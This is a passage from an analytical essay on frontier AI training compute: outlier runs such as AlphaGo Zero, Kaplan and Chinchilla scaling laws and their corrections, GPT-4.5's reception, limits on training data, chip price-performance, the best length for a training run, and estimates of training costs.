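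Rahman's correction to AlphaStar does not change this conclusion, because GPT-3 was the largest run on the chart. The earlier misreading would have overturned it, since at 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP AlphaStar would have used eight times as much compute as GPT-3 and been roughly on trend.

Sevilla and colleagues reached a different answer with more data. They collected data on 123 notable systems and divided those from 2010 onwards into two groups. "Large-scale" models, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, used far more compute than other systems of about the same date, and the rest were "regular-scale" models. Training compute kept growing in both groups after 2017.

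In 2024, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* instead tracked the ten largest models at any given time. The table gives all the results as doubling times.

| Series | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single run (Lyzhov) | 2018–2021 | over 3 years |
| Large-scale models (Sevilla and colleagues) | Dec 2017–Feb 2022 | 9 months |
| Regular-scale models (Sevilla and colleagues) | Dec 2017–Feb 2022 | 4 months |
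| Ten largest, including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero (Epoch AI) | 2018–2024 | 7 months |
| Ten largest, excluding those two (Epoch AI) | 2018–2024 | 6 months |

DeepMind built AlphaGo Master just before AlphaGo Zero, and these two programs account for most of the disagreement. Compute roughly doubled in the three years after AlphaGo Zero (October 2017). But if the count starts two months later, the trend line for large-scale models rises sixtyfold by early 2022, from about 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

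There is a case for leaving AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero out of the compute trend, because the long wait for a new record after them looks mostly like other developers catching up with one unusually large project. In the dataset of Sevilla and colleagues, AlphaGo Master used 22 times as much compute as any earlier system, and AlphaGo Zero doubled that. No model then passed AlphaGo Zero until August 2021, though GPT-3 came close. (By OpenAI's lower estimate for AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 used about twice as much compute.) Epoch AI finds that compute grew 4.2-fold a year after 2018 when the two programs are excluded. If the rest of the field had grown at that rate from January 2017, it would have needed a little over two and a half years to make up the 44-fold lead. It would have caught up in the autumn of 2019, some months before GPT-3 arrived in May 2020.

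But leaving out the outliers also hides evidence. According to the prestige argument, AlphaGo Zero was a special purchase that no sponsor would soon repeat, so an analyst who excludes it removes the main evidence for that argument. The line between large-scale models and the rest is also partly subjective. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large-scale models by eye, then found a numerical threshold that reproduced their choice. Other thresholds gave similar growth rates, but the large-scale group had only 15 models after December 2017, and its doubling time could plausibly be anything from 5 to 15 months.

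This evidence does not support the claim that compute plateaued. For nearly four years, no single training run clearly set a new compute record, but the compute used for the ten largest models kept growing, even with both AlphaGo programs included.

However, Epoch AI finds that compute growth slowed around 2018 even without the two programs. It is not confident about the cause, but suggests that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could expand them quickly. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to build. This explanation does not depend on researchers running out of headline benchmarks to win.

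Dollar estimates give the prestige argument more support. Sevilla and colleagues quote rough costs of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3. These estimates come from different people using different prices, but even Carey's lower figure of $10 million for AlphaGo Zero is more than twice the GPT-3 estimate. DeepMind may have spent more on Go in 2017 than anyone spent on a single run for several years afterwards. The wider group of compute-intensive models shows no such dip. Cottier and colleagues find that the amortised cost of training these models rose about 2.4-fold a year from 2016.

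### From images to games to language

In a 2022 analysis for CSET, Lohn and Musser describe how the largest models moved from one kind of task to another. In the early years of deep learning, the largest models classified images. Once these models beat people at some tasks, researchers moved on, and by the mid-2010s the largest models were playing games. A new network design called the transformer then drew attention to language, and the largest models became text generators such as GPT-3. Compute continued to grow through each of these changes.

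Lohn and Musser write that training compute grew "more or less uninterrupted" from AlexNet to GPT-3, doubling every 3.4 months, but their own figures show more of an interruption. GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, compared with 20,000 on their trend line. The shortfall is hard to see on a chart that covers a 600,000-fold increase, but it raises the average doubling time since AlexNet to almost five months.

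Training compute for language models was also growing well before OpenAI and DeepMind had finished with video games. Google was already using large amounts of compute on language before DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI estimated that Google's 2016 translation system, which went into a product, took 79 petaflop/s-days to train, hundreds of times more than a leading image classifier of two years earlier. The training compute of language models then grew about 9.5-fold a year from mid-2017, by Epoch AI's estimate, and reached the overall frontier around mid-2020.

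After researchers beat one famous image-recognition test, they kept building bigger models for harder ones. Sevilla and colleagues find that the compute used to train notable vision models doubled about every six months from 2009 to 2022, even though, according to Hernandez and Brown, reaching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. For games, Sevilla and colleagues found no consistent trend, but they had only 13 systems. One explanation they suggest is that researchers had never tried to advance game-playing systems as systematically.

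A target's fame is a poor guide to how much compute it will take. DeepMind had named proteins as a goal after Go, and its program AlphaFold made great progress in predicting their shapes. Lyzhov estimated that the first version used about 10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total.

The evidence from these years supports the premises of the prestige argument fairly well. DeepMind and OpenAI both stopped working on games they had won while their programs were still improving, and one person working in his spare time then cut the cost of a superhuman Go program to the price of a car. The argument's conclusion is weaker because it treats the budget for a game as the budget for AI. OpenAI beat the Dota champions in April 2019 and no longer needed the game. Thirteen months later it published GPT-3, which had taken nearly five times the compute it had reported for Dota. The compute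 figures alone don't show whether OpenAI built GPT-3 for prestige, as a product or as an experiment.

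## Why more compute kept improving models

Before paying to train GPT-3, OpenAI had reason to expect it to be good. In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, reported that a language model's error falls along a smooth curve as its training compute grows. Researchers call a formula fitted to such a curve a scaling law. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, came out four months before the GPT-3 paper.

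The error here is the loss. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and its loss on each token of text is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. Researchers average this over a large amount of text that was not in the training data. A loss of zero would mean perfect prediction, while a loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14% (e^−2).

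### The power law of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They varied the size of the model from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and the size of the dataset from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. Three formulas fitted the results, each of which holds when the other two inputs are plentiful:

loss ≈ (8.8 × 10^13 ÷ parameters)^0.076

loss ≈ (5.4 × 10^13 ÷ training tokens)^0.095

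loss ≈ (3.1 × 10^8 ÷ compute in petaflop/s-days)^0.050

These are power laws, so multiplying the input by a given number always cuts the loss by the same percentage. Ten times as much compute cuts it by about 11%. The compute formula held across a 100-million-fold range. The network's shape hardly mattered, and a model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48. A developer could therefore expect to improve a model by spending more on compute, without inventing a better design.

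Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra compute to train a bigger model. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.5 times as large, but trained on only 1.8 times as much data. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss.

GPT-3 followed this pattern. It had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and trained on 300 billion tokens. It won little prestige among researchers at first. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, many of them scoffed at the waste of training such a huge model for moderate gains in test scores. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about the model, took the opposite view because the benefits of size had not run out, although most people, including the essay's author, had expected them to by then. Other developers soon built larger models. DeepMind's Gopher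 had 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion, but both trained on about as much text as GPT-3.

The 2020 paper also warned that the curve has to flatten somewhere, because some of what people write is unpredictable and no model can reach zero loss. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their formulas began to contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, because their training recipe added data too slowly to support the predicted gains. They guessed that language models might reach their best possible performance near that point, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-3 came close to that point. GPT-4 used roughly 230,000 petaflop/s-days, well past the upper end of the range, and was much better than GPT-3.

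### How Chinchilla changed the recipe

The slow growth of training data turned out to be a mistake. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to find the best balance of model size and data. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time and recorded which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and found the model size with the lowest loss for each. Third, they fitted a single formula to all the runs. All three methods showed that size and data should grow in roughly equal proportions, so ten times the compute should be used to train a model about three times as large on about three times as much text.

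Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the training schedule. Training adjusts a model's parameters in large steps at first and smaller ones later. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run and treated losses from partway through as the results of shorter runs. A model at that point has not yet had its final small adjustments, so its loss is higher than if the schedule had been set to end there. This distorted their estimate of the value of data.

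Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a bigger cause in how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They had left out the embeddings, the table that converts tokens into numbers. This table is a small share of a large model, but by Pearce and Song's formula it makes up half of a model with about 20 million parameters, and many of the models in the 2020 study were small. Pearce and Song used the DeepMind formula to simulate 20 models of the sizes used in 2020, and left the embeddings out of the parameter count. They got advice close to the original advice to favour size.

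The DeepMind formula has three terms:

loss = E + A ÷ parameters^α + B ÷ tokens^β

E is the lowest loss any model could reach, set by the unpredictability of the text itself. The next term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the last is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from a chart by reading the colour of each dot, fitted the formula again, and found that the published constants did not match the data. The margins of error around the advice were also so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 runs. The DeepMind team confirmed that the constants were wrong partly because it had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made its fitting program stop too early. Rounding β for publication made the fit even worse.

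| | E | A | B | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 2,085.4 | 0.348 | 0.366 |

The correction strengthened the main advice. The corrected fit implies about 20 tokens per parameter for a large model, in line with the other two methods, while the original fit implied about 70.

DeepMind had already tested that ratio at full scale by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. By the corrected formula, Gopher's limited size added only 0.050 to its loss, while its limited data added 0.132. For Chinchilla the figures are 0.082 and 0.075, a smaller total. On MMLU, an exam-style test of 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four.

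### What ten times the compute buys

Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. Together with the corrected formula, this rule gives the one split between model size and data that minimizes loss for any compute budget.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Best model size (parameters) | Best amount of data (tokens) | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 0.073 | 0.069 | 1.960 |
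| 10^25 | 310 billion | 5.3 trillion | 0.048 | 0.046 | 1.912 |
| 10^26 | 1.0 trillion | 16 trillion | 0.032 | 0.031 | 1.880 |

Going from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP lowers the loss by 0.048. The next tenfold increase lowers it by 0.032, and one more would lower it by 0.021. Each step removes about a third of the remaining loss above the floor but takes ten times as much compute as the last. Each operation in the second step therefore lowers the loss by about a fifteenth as much as one in the first.

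These drops look tiny. The model at 10^25 FLOP typically gives the right token about 5% more probability than the model at 10^24, and the next tenfold increase in compute adds about 3%.

The floor determines how much is left to gain, but it is the least certain part of the calculation. It is 1.69 with the published constants and 1.82 with the corrected ones. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refitted the same experiments, using only runs below 10^21 FLOP and a different way of measuring errors, and got 1.91. That is higher than the loss the corrected formula predicts at 10^26 FLOP. The fits agree that returns diminish, but a forecast five orders of magnitude beyond the data should not be the basis for judging how close the gains are to running out.

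### Why a forecast matters to a sponsor

To judge whether a large training run is worth paying for, a developer can train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses and use it to predict the large model's loss. Several teams have recently checked such forecasts. *Predict before you train* (2026) tested them on models of particle collisions. It fitted a formula to runs of up to 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and the five models trained afterwards all had losses within 0.7% of the predicted values. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a language model trained with eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Its loss was on the curve or slightly below it, as were its scores on a standard group of tasks.

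These forecasts get less accurate the further they extend beyond the small runs, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains. If the small runs only narrow the exponent to between 0.17 and 0.19, the two values give forecasts of the avoidable loss that differ by about 5% after a tenfold increase in compute and by about 15% after a thousandfold one. Leaving out the floor, as Kaplan and colleagues did, can cause larger errors. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), a formula without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 too low for a model with 12 billion parameters. Adding the floor cut the average error in forecasts for LAMBADA, a test of guessing a passage's last word, from 22% to 6% for one family of models and to 10% for another.

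Researchers still disagree about the best scaling formula. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the 2020 and 2022 versions, and in one set of tests it cut prediction error by about two-thirds for models larger than those used to fit it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that even models with a few million parameters follow scaling laws if researchers tune each one carefully, but it warns against careless extrapolation.

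A one-off contest gives a sponsor much less basis for planning than language model training gives a developer. Playing strength rises predictably with compute in some games, as Jones found with Hex, but the prize comes at a single threshold, and a run that stops just short wins nothing. A language model run that misses its target still produces a better model than the last one, and the developer can estimate fairly well in advance how much lower its loss will be.

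Predictable results help explain why large companies kept approving bigger runs. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, a computer scientist sceptical of scaling, calls size the "most de-risked tool" for getting improvements. She says it suits quarterly planning because proposing a bigger model is safer than proposing an untried technique. But managers may then choose scale because its results are easier to forecast, even when a riskier idea would give better value.

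### Loss is not revenue

The formula predicts how much a larger run lowers the loss, but not how much money that reduction will bring in. On chips like the H100, rented at $2 an hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and one of 10^26 about $139 million. The extra $125 million lowers the predicted loss by 0.032. Leaving aside the cost of serving customers, a company that would otherwise sell $100 million of services over the model's life must more than double its sales to recover that money. Under the same scaling law, a company that would otherwise sell $10 billion needs only about 1% more.

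Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) describes the scaling laws as evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". With the 2020 exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. The steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much, and in most fields, needing to increase an input that much would be seen as a sign of failure. But Forethought also points out that financial returns need not follow the same curve, because a small improvement in accuracy might let a model do a job it previously could not. If income rises faster than cost, a few rich companies will each invest as much as they can. Garfinkel's worry about low returns concerned progress per unit of compute, so it can be right even if the spending is profitable.

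Whether lower loss leads to more income depends partly on what the model can do. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvements in loss might hide sudden changes in ability, and said that someone needed to check whether lower loss improved performance on useful tasks. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) separates two claims that people often conflate. Experiments can refute the claim that error falls as a power law with compute. But the paper argues that no experiment can refute the claim that new abilities appear as error falls, because that claim doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when.

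In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed existing results for individual tasks and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. In the rest, performance might vary erratically or even get worse as models grew. Small changes in the experimental set-up could change the pattern completely. *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws* replies that the percentage depends on which graphs look predictable, and that reasonable people may judge this differently.

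*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found a closer link between loss and task performance. It trained small models on fresh, repeated and paraphrased text, and models with the same loss performed about equally well on tasks, whichever kind of text they had trained on. This result and the earlier one can both be right, because average performance over many tasks changes more smoothly than performance on any one task. A sponsor can therefore forecast general improvement fairly safely, but not that the next model will manage a particular customer's job.

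The link between predicting web text and gaining useful skills may also weaken as models improve. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a post by a researcher who trains models and admits to relying partly on intuition, argues that developers wanted a system that could write code and solve mathematical problems, not a predictor of random web pages. When a weak model gets better at predicting web text, it improves at these skills too. A strong model has already learned the common patterns, and much of what remains is gossip, odd phrasing and the habits of particular forums. The post recommends training on text that contains more of the skills customers want.

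Developers have also stopped aiming for the lowest loss they can reach with their compute. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, finds that models have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the optimal size under the Chinchilla formula, while training on more text than is optimal under it. A smaller model costs less to run each time somebody uses it, so this choice makes more sense for a company that expects many customers than for one that wants a single impressive demonstration.

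### GPT-4.5 against the trend

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, after two years of new models that were all smaller than GPT-4. It used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and many people found it disappointing. Two former employees told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had meant it to be GPT-5, but that its overall improvement was never big enough. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

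*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* tests whether more pretraining compute still improved benchmark scores. It uses eight text-only Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, as examples of models that differ mainly in compute. Meta released them within eight months in 2024, so the post assumes that its methods changed little between them. The post fits a curve relating their pretraining compute to their benchmark scores, then uses it to predict GPT-4.5's scores from an estimate of that model's compute, about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the trend.

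The test relies on extrapolation, because GPT-4.5's estimated compute is about six times that of the largest Llama model, and OpenAI has not disclosed the actual figure. Meta and OpenAI also used different data and post-training. One commenter on the post pointed out that post-training had become more effective and perhaps more focused on the benchmarks, so without access to the models before post-training, nobody can tell how much of a score comes from pretraining. The result is better evidence that returns have not collapsed than it is of their exact size.

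If the post is right, people were disappointed because they compared GPT-4.5 with the wrong models. By 2025 they were used to systems that had improved much through better data and post-training, some of them a quarter or an eighth of GPT-4's size. OpenAI's own o3-mini, a model trained to reason step by step, beat GPT-4.5 on some tests at a fiftieth of the price. Six weeks after launching GPT-4.5, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw it. The extra compute had improved the model roughly as much as the trend predicted, but not enough to sell it beside cheaper ones. OpenAI then used less training compute for GPT-5, which Epoch AI attributes to a focus on scaling up post-training.

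In later data, models trained with more compute still perform better. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a research page updated in November 2026, states that training with more compute, power and data has consistently led to better performance. Ruiloba Portilla compared models given the same number of tokens to reason with before answering, and those trained with more compute scored higher at every token budget. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and those trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,000.

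Models with more training compute are often newer, which could explain some of that gap. A cleaner comparison uses two models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger model had nine times the training compute and scored higher at every reasoning budget, and its advantage grew fastest on some of the harder tests. Ruiloba Portilla wrote the analysis on a fellowship at MIRI, a group that wants governments to cap training compute, but others can easily check the comparison.

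### Hooker's case against scale

In her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and performance has become uncertain and is changing quickly. Her best-known evidence is a list of small models that beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23, also with 8 billion, outperforms BLOOM with 176 billion. She also finds that on a public leaderboard of open models, more and more large models score below the best model with fewer than 13 billion parameters.

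Hooker attributes this progress to techniques that add little training compute, such as cleaning data, training small models on the outputs of larger ones, teaching models to follow instructions and letting them reason before they answer. She also stresses that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss. In her view, developers who keep adding compute are missing better uses of their effort, and universities that could not afford giant training runs may be able to contribute again.

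Her examples show that parameter count is a poor guide to quality, but not that compute has stopped helping. The first point was already clear when Chinchilla outperformed a model more than seven times its size. Training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters, and a small model can train on far more text. Her comparisons are also between newer and older models, so the results reflect better methods and data as well as size. Scaling laws describe what happens when a developer changes the amount of compute and keeps the method the same, as OpenAI nearly did with its two gpt-oss models. The critique of loss as a measure is harder to answer, because GPT-4.5 followed the trend and still failed to win customers.

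*The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* adds Gary Marcus's argument that the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was marginal, while earlier generations had been so much better that nobody needed a benchmark to notice. But GPT-5 is a bad test of scale, because OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who asked in 2024 whether anyone would really train models costing hundreds of billions of dollars, and said that at some point "the scaling paradigm breaks down". His concern applies even if the scaling laws hold, because the gain they predict can still cost more than anyone will pay.

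### Running out of text

The formula also shows why data could become a problem. If a developer enlarges the model without adding text, the penalty for size shrinks towards zero but the penalty for data stays the same. With 40 trillion tokens, about the size of the largest datasets that developers disclosed in early 2025, the corrected constants give a data penalty of 0.022. Under the same constants, 40 trillion tokens is the best amount for a run of about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, only slightly more compute than Grok 4 used. These figures are only a rough guide because they assume a dense model and DeepMind's 2022 mix of text.

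*Slowdown After 2028* argues that the real shortage is worse, because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which get more from a given amount of compute but need more text. Meta found that about 40 tokens per parameter worked best for its largest Llama 3 model. A mixture that uses one thirty-second of its network at a time needs about six times as many tokens for each active parameter, or 240. The post applies this ratio to a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which it thought developers would have the chips for in 2026:

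active parameters = √(4 × 10^27 ÷ (6 × 240)) ≈ 1.7 trillion

tokens = 240 × 1.7 trillion ≈ 400 trillion

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held an estimated 240 trillion tokens up to 2023, including the junk that developers normally filter out.

Developers can use the same text more than once. In earlier experiments cited in the post, training on a dataset about five times worked nearly as well as training on five times as much fresh text, and up to 15 passes brought some benefit. Forty trillion tokens repeated five times would cover half of the 400 trillion needed. At 5 × 10^28 FLOP, the requirement rises to 1,400 trillion, or 100 trillion tokens repeated 14 times, which, according to the post, probably wouldn't work well.

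A commenter thought even this was too hopeful. The experiments on repetition used datasets of less than a trillion tokens. A much larger dataset may already explain the same idea hundreds of times in different words, so repeating it could help less than it did in the experiments. Another commenter replied that more text keeps helping even when most of it repeats what earlier text covered, because many facts and patterns are so rare that they may appear only once in a hundred billion tokens.

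Recent experiments indicate that repeating training text lowers the return on compute, but that a developer can still estimate that return in advance. *InfoLaw* (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on mixtures of good and bad text, with repetition, and found that at high compute the usual formula predicted a lower loss than the models reached. A formula that counted how much information the model could still get from the text did better. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* fitted a law for repeated text to models with 14 million and 30 million parameters. The law gave reasonable forecasts for models of up to 600 million parameters that went through their data as many as 64 times.

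Some of the people who built GPT-4.5 expected data to become the main constraint. Weights & Biases quotes them as saying researchers would now be "stacking data efficiency wins", 10% here and 20% there, as they had once done with compute. Developers are also making new text. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, they pay people to do difficult tasks and write down their reasoning, and they use models to generate examples of skills that rarely appear on the web. This could ease the shortage, but it costs money and uses compute, so a lack of free text might change how developers divide their training budgets without reducing the total.

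## What makes training cost rise

A training run gets more expensive when its compute grows faster than chips get cheaper. In yearly terms:

cost growth = growth in training compute ÷ growth in price-performance

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train frontier language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that chip performance per dollar had grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Dividing compute growth by the growth in performance per dollar implies that training cost rises about 3.4-fold a year, close to the 3.5-fold growth that Epoch AI reports.

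The match is partly luck, because the two periods start three years apart and Epoch AI's 90% range for the growth in compute runs from fourfold to sixfold a year. Even if price-performance improves by exactly 1.49-fold a year, cost could be growing by between 2.7-fold and fourfold a year.

By this formula, cheaper computation explains about a quarter of the growth in compute, and extra spending explains the rest. Growth rates multiply, so their logarithms give the shares, and log 1.49 is about a quarter of log 5. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to spending. If every sponsor froze its training budget, the largest runs could still grow by about half each year.

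### How fast chips get cheaper

Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips grew 1.49-fold a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025 (90% range 1.36 to 1.66). For each quarter, it divided the total peak performance of all the AI chips sold by what buyers paid for them. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. If training compute had grown exactly fivefold a year, and developers had trained on the chips they had just bought, cost would have grown 4.7-fold a year in the first period and 2.5-fold in the second. A trend estimated from only a year or two of cost data can therefore be too high or too low.

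Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones gets the same score for both. A FLOP count, however, gives 8-bit and 16-bit operations equal weight. A developer that switches a training run from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic therefore gets up to twice as many FLOP for the same money, and its costs grow more slowly than the formula predicts.

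Other ways of measuring give slower progress. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years and their release prices doubled every 5.03 years. These rates imply that speed per dollar grew 1.41-fold a year, compared with 1.32-fold for 32-bit arithmetic.

The figure of 1.49 also covers only the price of the chip. An older Epoch AI measure uses the price of a whole eight-chip server, divided by eight. Costs outside the chip may matter. A study of more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, quoted by Human Progress, found that performance grew 2.5-fold a year while hardware cost doubled. Performance per dollar therefore grew only 1.25-fold a year. At that rate, if compute grew fivefold a year, training cost would grow fourfold.

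### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

A developer can increase the compute used in a training run by adding chips, training for longer or buying faster chips. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of these, using models that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive at any time since 2018.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69-fold | 40% |
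| Longer runs | 1.53-fold | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 27% |

The shares are again based on the logarithms of the growth rates. The three rates multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly, because developers disclose different details about different models, so each trend is based on a different set of models. For the models with all three details, the product grew 4.3-fold a year. Developers may also have kept their chips busier. Utilisation rose about 1.1-fold a year among the 22 models with an estimate, which would account for 7% of the growth, but Epoch AI left it out because the sample was small.

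Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* reports that Google used 800 graphics processors for a 2016 system, and that Meta used 16,384 H100s for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024.

More chips and longer runs together increased chip-hours about 2.6-fold a year. Both raise the amortised cost of a run, but adding chips also means that a sponsor has to find the money to buy them, and the purchase price can be 10 to 100 times the amortised cost. Doubling the length of a run on an existing cluster doubles the amortised cost without requiring any new chips. Each generation of faster chips has also tended to cost more than the last.

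Longer runs help explain why training compute grew fivefold a year while the performance of the leading supercomputers grew only 2.5-fold. Frontier language-model runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, which, combined with the faster supercomputers, would account for compute growth of about 3.5-fold a year. The remaining gap may come from developers giving a larger share of a cluster to one run or combining several clusters, though the two studies also cover different systems.

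### How long a run should last

Runs can't keep getting longer at this rate, for an economic reason. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date and has a fixed budget for chips. Starting early gives the run more time, but the developer has to use the chips and training methods of the starting date. Starting later means better chips and methods but less time. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous yearly rate g, a run that lasts L years is worth

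effective compute ∝ L × e^(−gL)

This is greatest when L = 1 ÷ g. Epoch AI assumes that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year and that hardware price-performance improves 1.35-fold. The rate g is then ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in both rates, Epoch AI puts the limit between 6.1 and 14.2 months. Starting early can waste compute, as in OpenAI's ten-month Dota run, where retraining with the final version took only a fifth of the compute.

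Under the formula, effective compute falls slowly on either side of the peak. With the same budget for chips, a six-month run has 94% of the effective compute of an 8.6-month run and frees the cluster almost three months sooner. A developer with other uses for the chips may therefore stop well before the 8.6-month limit. A year-long run also reaches only 94%, so training past the limit would delay the model and make it worse.

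An earlier version of Epoch AI's analysis also counted growth in budgets, since a developer who waits can afford more chips. With budgets growing 3.5-fold a year, the formula gives a best training run length of about four and a half months. Epoch AI now gives budget growth less weight because developers can add newly bought chips partway through a run, although that takes engineering work.

If training runs keep lengthening as they have since 2020, they will reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. Compute growth would then fall from about fivefold to 3.6-fold a year if nothing else changed. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, which would mean building clusters faster or spreading a run across several sites. But the number of chips per run would then have to grow about 2.4-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold, so purchase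 costs would rise faster.

Growth in training spending could slow in 2027 because runs have reached their best length. If the slowdown followed a string of famous benchmark victories, people could mistake it for sponsors losing interest.

### What Cottier and colleagues counted

The most detailed study of training costs is the 2024 paper by Cottier and colleagues. They started with 276 notable models whose training compute they could estimate, dating from October 2015 to the end of 2023, and kept the 41 that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out. They also collected 142 historical prices for 24 kinds of chip.

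The cost estimate for each model starts with what its hardware would have cost to buy. Where only the price of a single chip was known, that price is multiplied by 1.64 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.23 to cover the network that connects the servers, so a $15,000 chip counts as about $30,000. The estimate then amortises this value, counting depreciation from the date the chip became available, and adds electricity.

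Google's TPUs were the hardest chips to price because Google had never sold them. One method, based on manufacturing costs, gave $2,200 to $2,650 per chip. The other, based on what a similar Nvidia chip would have sold for, gave $9,800 to $12,100. Cottier and colleagues used a value in between, a little over $5,000, so their cost estimate for a Google model could easily be off by a factor of two. This may be why Gemini 1.0 Ultra appears to have cost less than GPT-4 ($30 million compared with $40 million), even though Epoch AI estimates that it used more than twice as much compute.

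On average, AI chips accounted for 44% of the cost of a final training run, other server components for 29%, networking for 17% and energy for 9%. The cost therefore depends far more on hardware prices than on electricity prices, though an electricity shortage can still delay a run.

Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of developing GPT-3, OPT-175B (Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3), GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, including staff. They found that hardware made up 47–64% of the total, research and engineering staff 29–49%, and energy 2–6%. Without equity, staff made up a third of the cost or less.

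The staff figures are rough estimates. Cottier and colleagues counted the contributors named in each paper, guessed how much of their time each had spent on the model (a range of 5% to 80% for most models), and assumed typical pay at technology companies. Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share partly because Google listed 941 contributors, compared with 284 for GPT-4.

From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the hardware cost of developing the model rose from $4 million to $90 million, yet staff's share of the total hardly changed. OpenAI's spending on staff must have risen about as fast as its spending on chips, so a chart of compute costs leaves out a large and growing expense. The study excludes data-centre buildings and the cost of obtaining training data.

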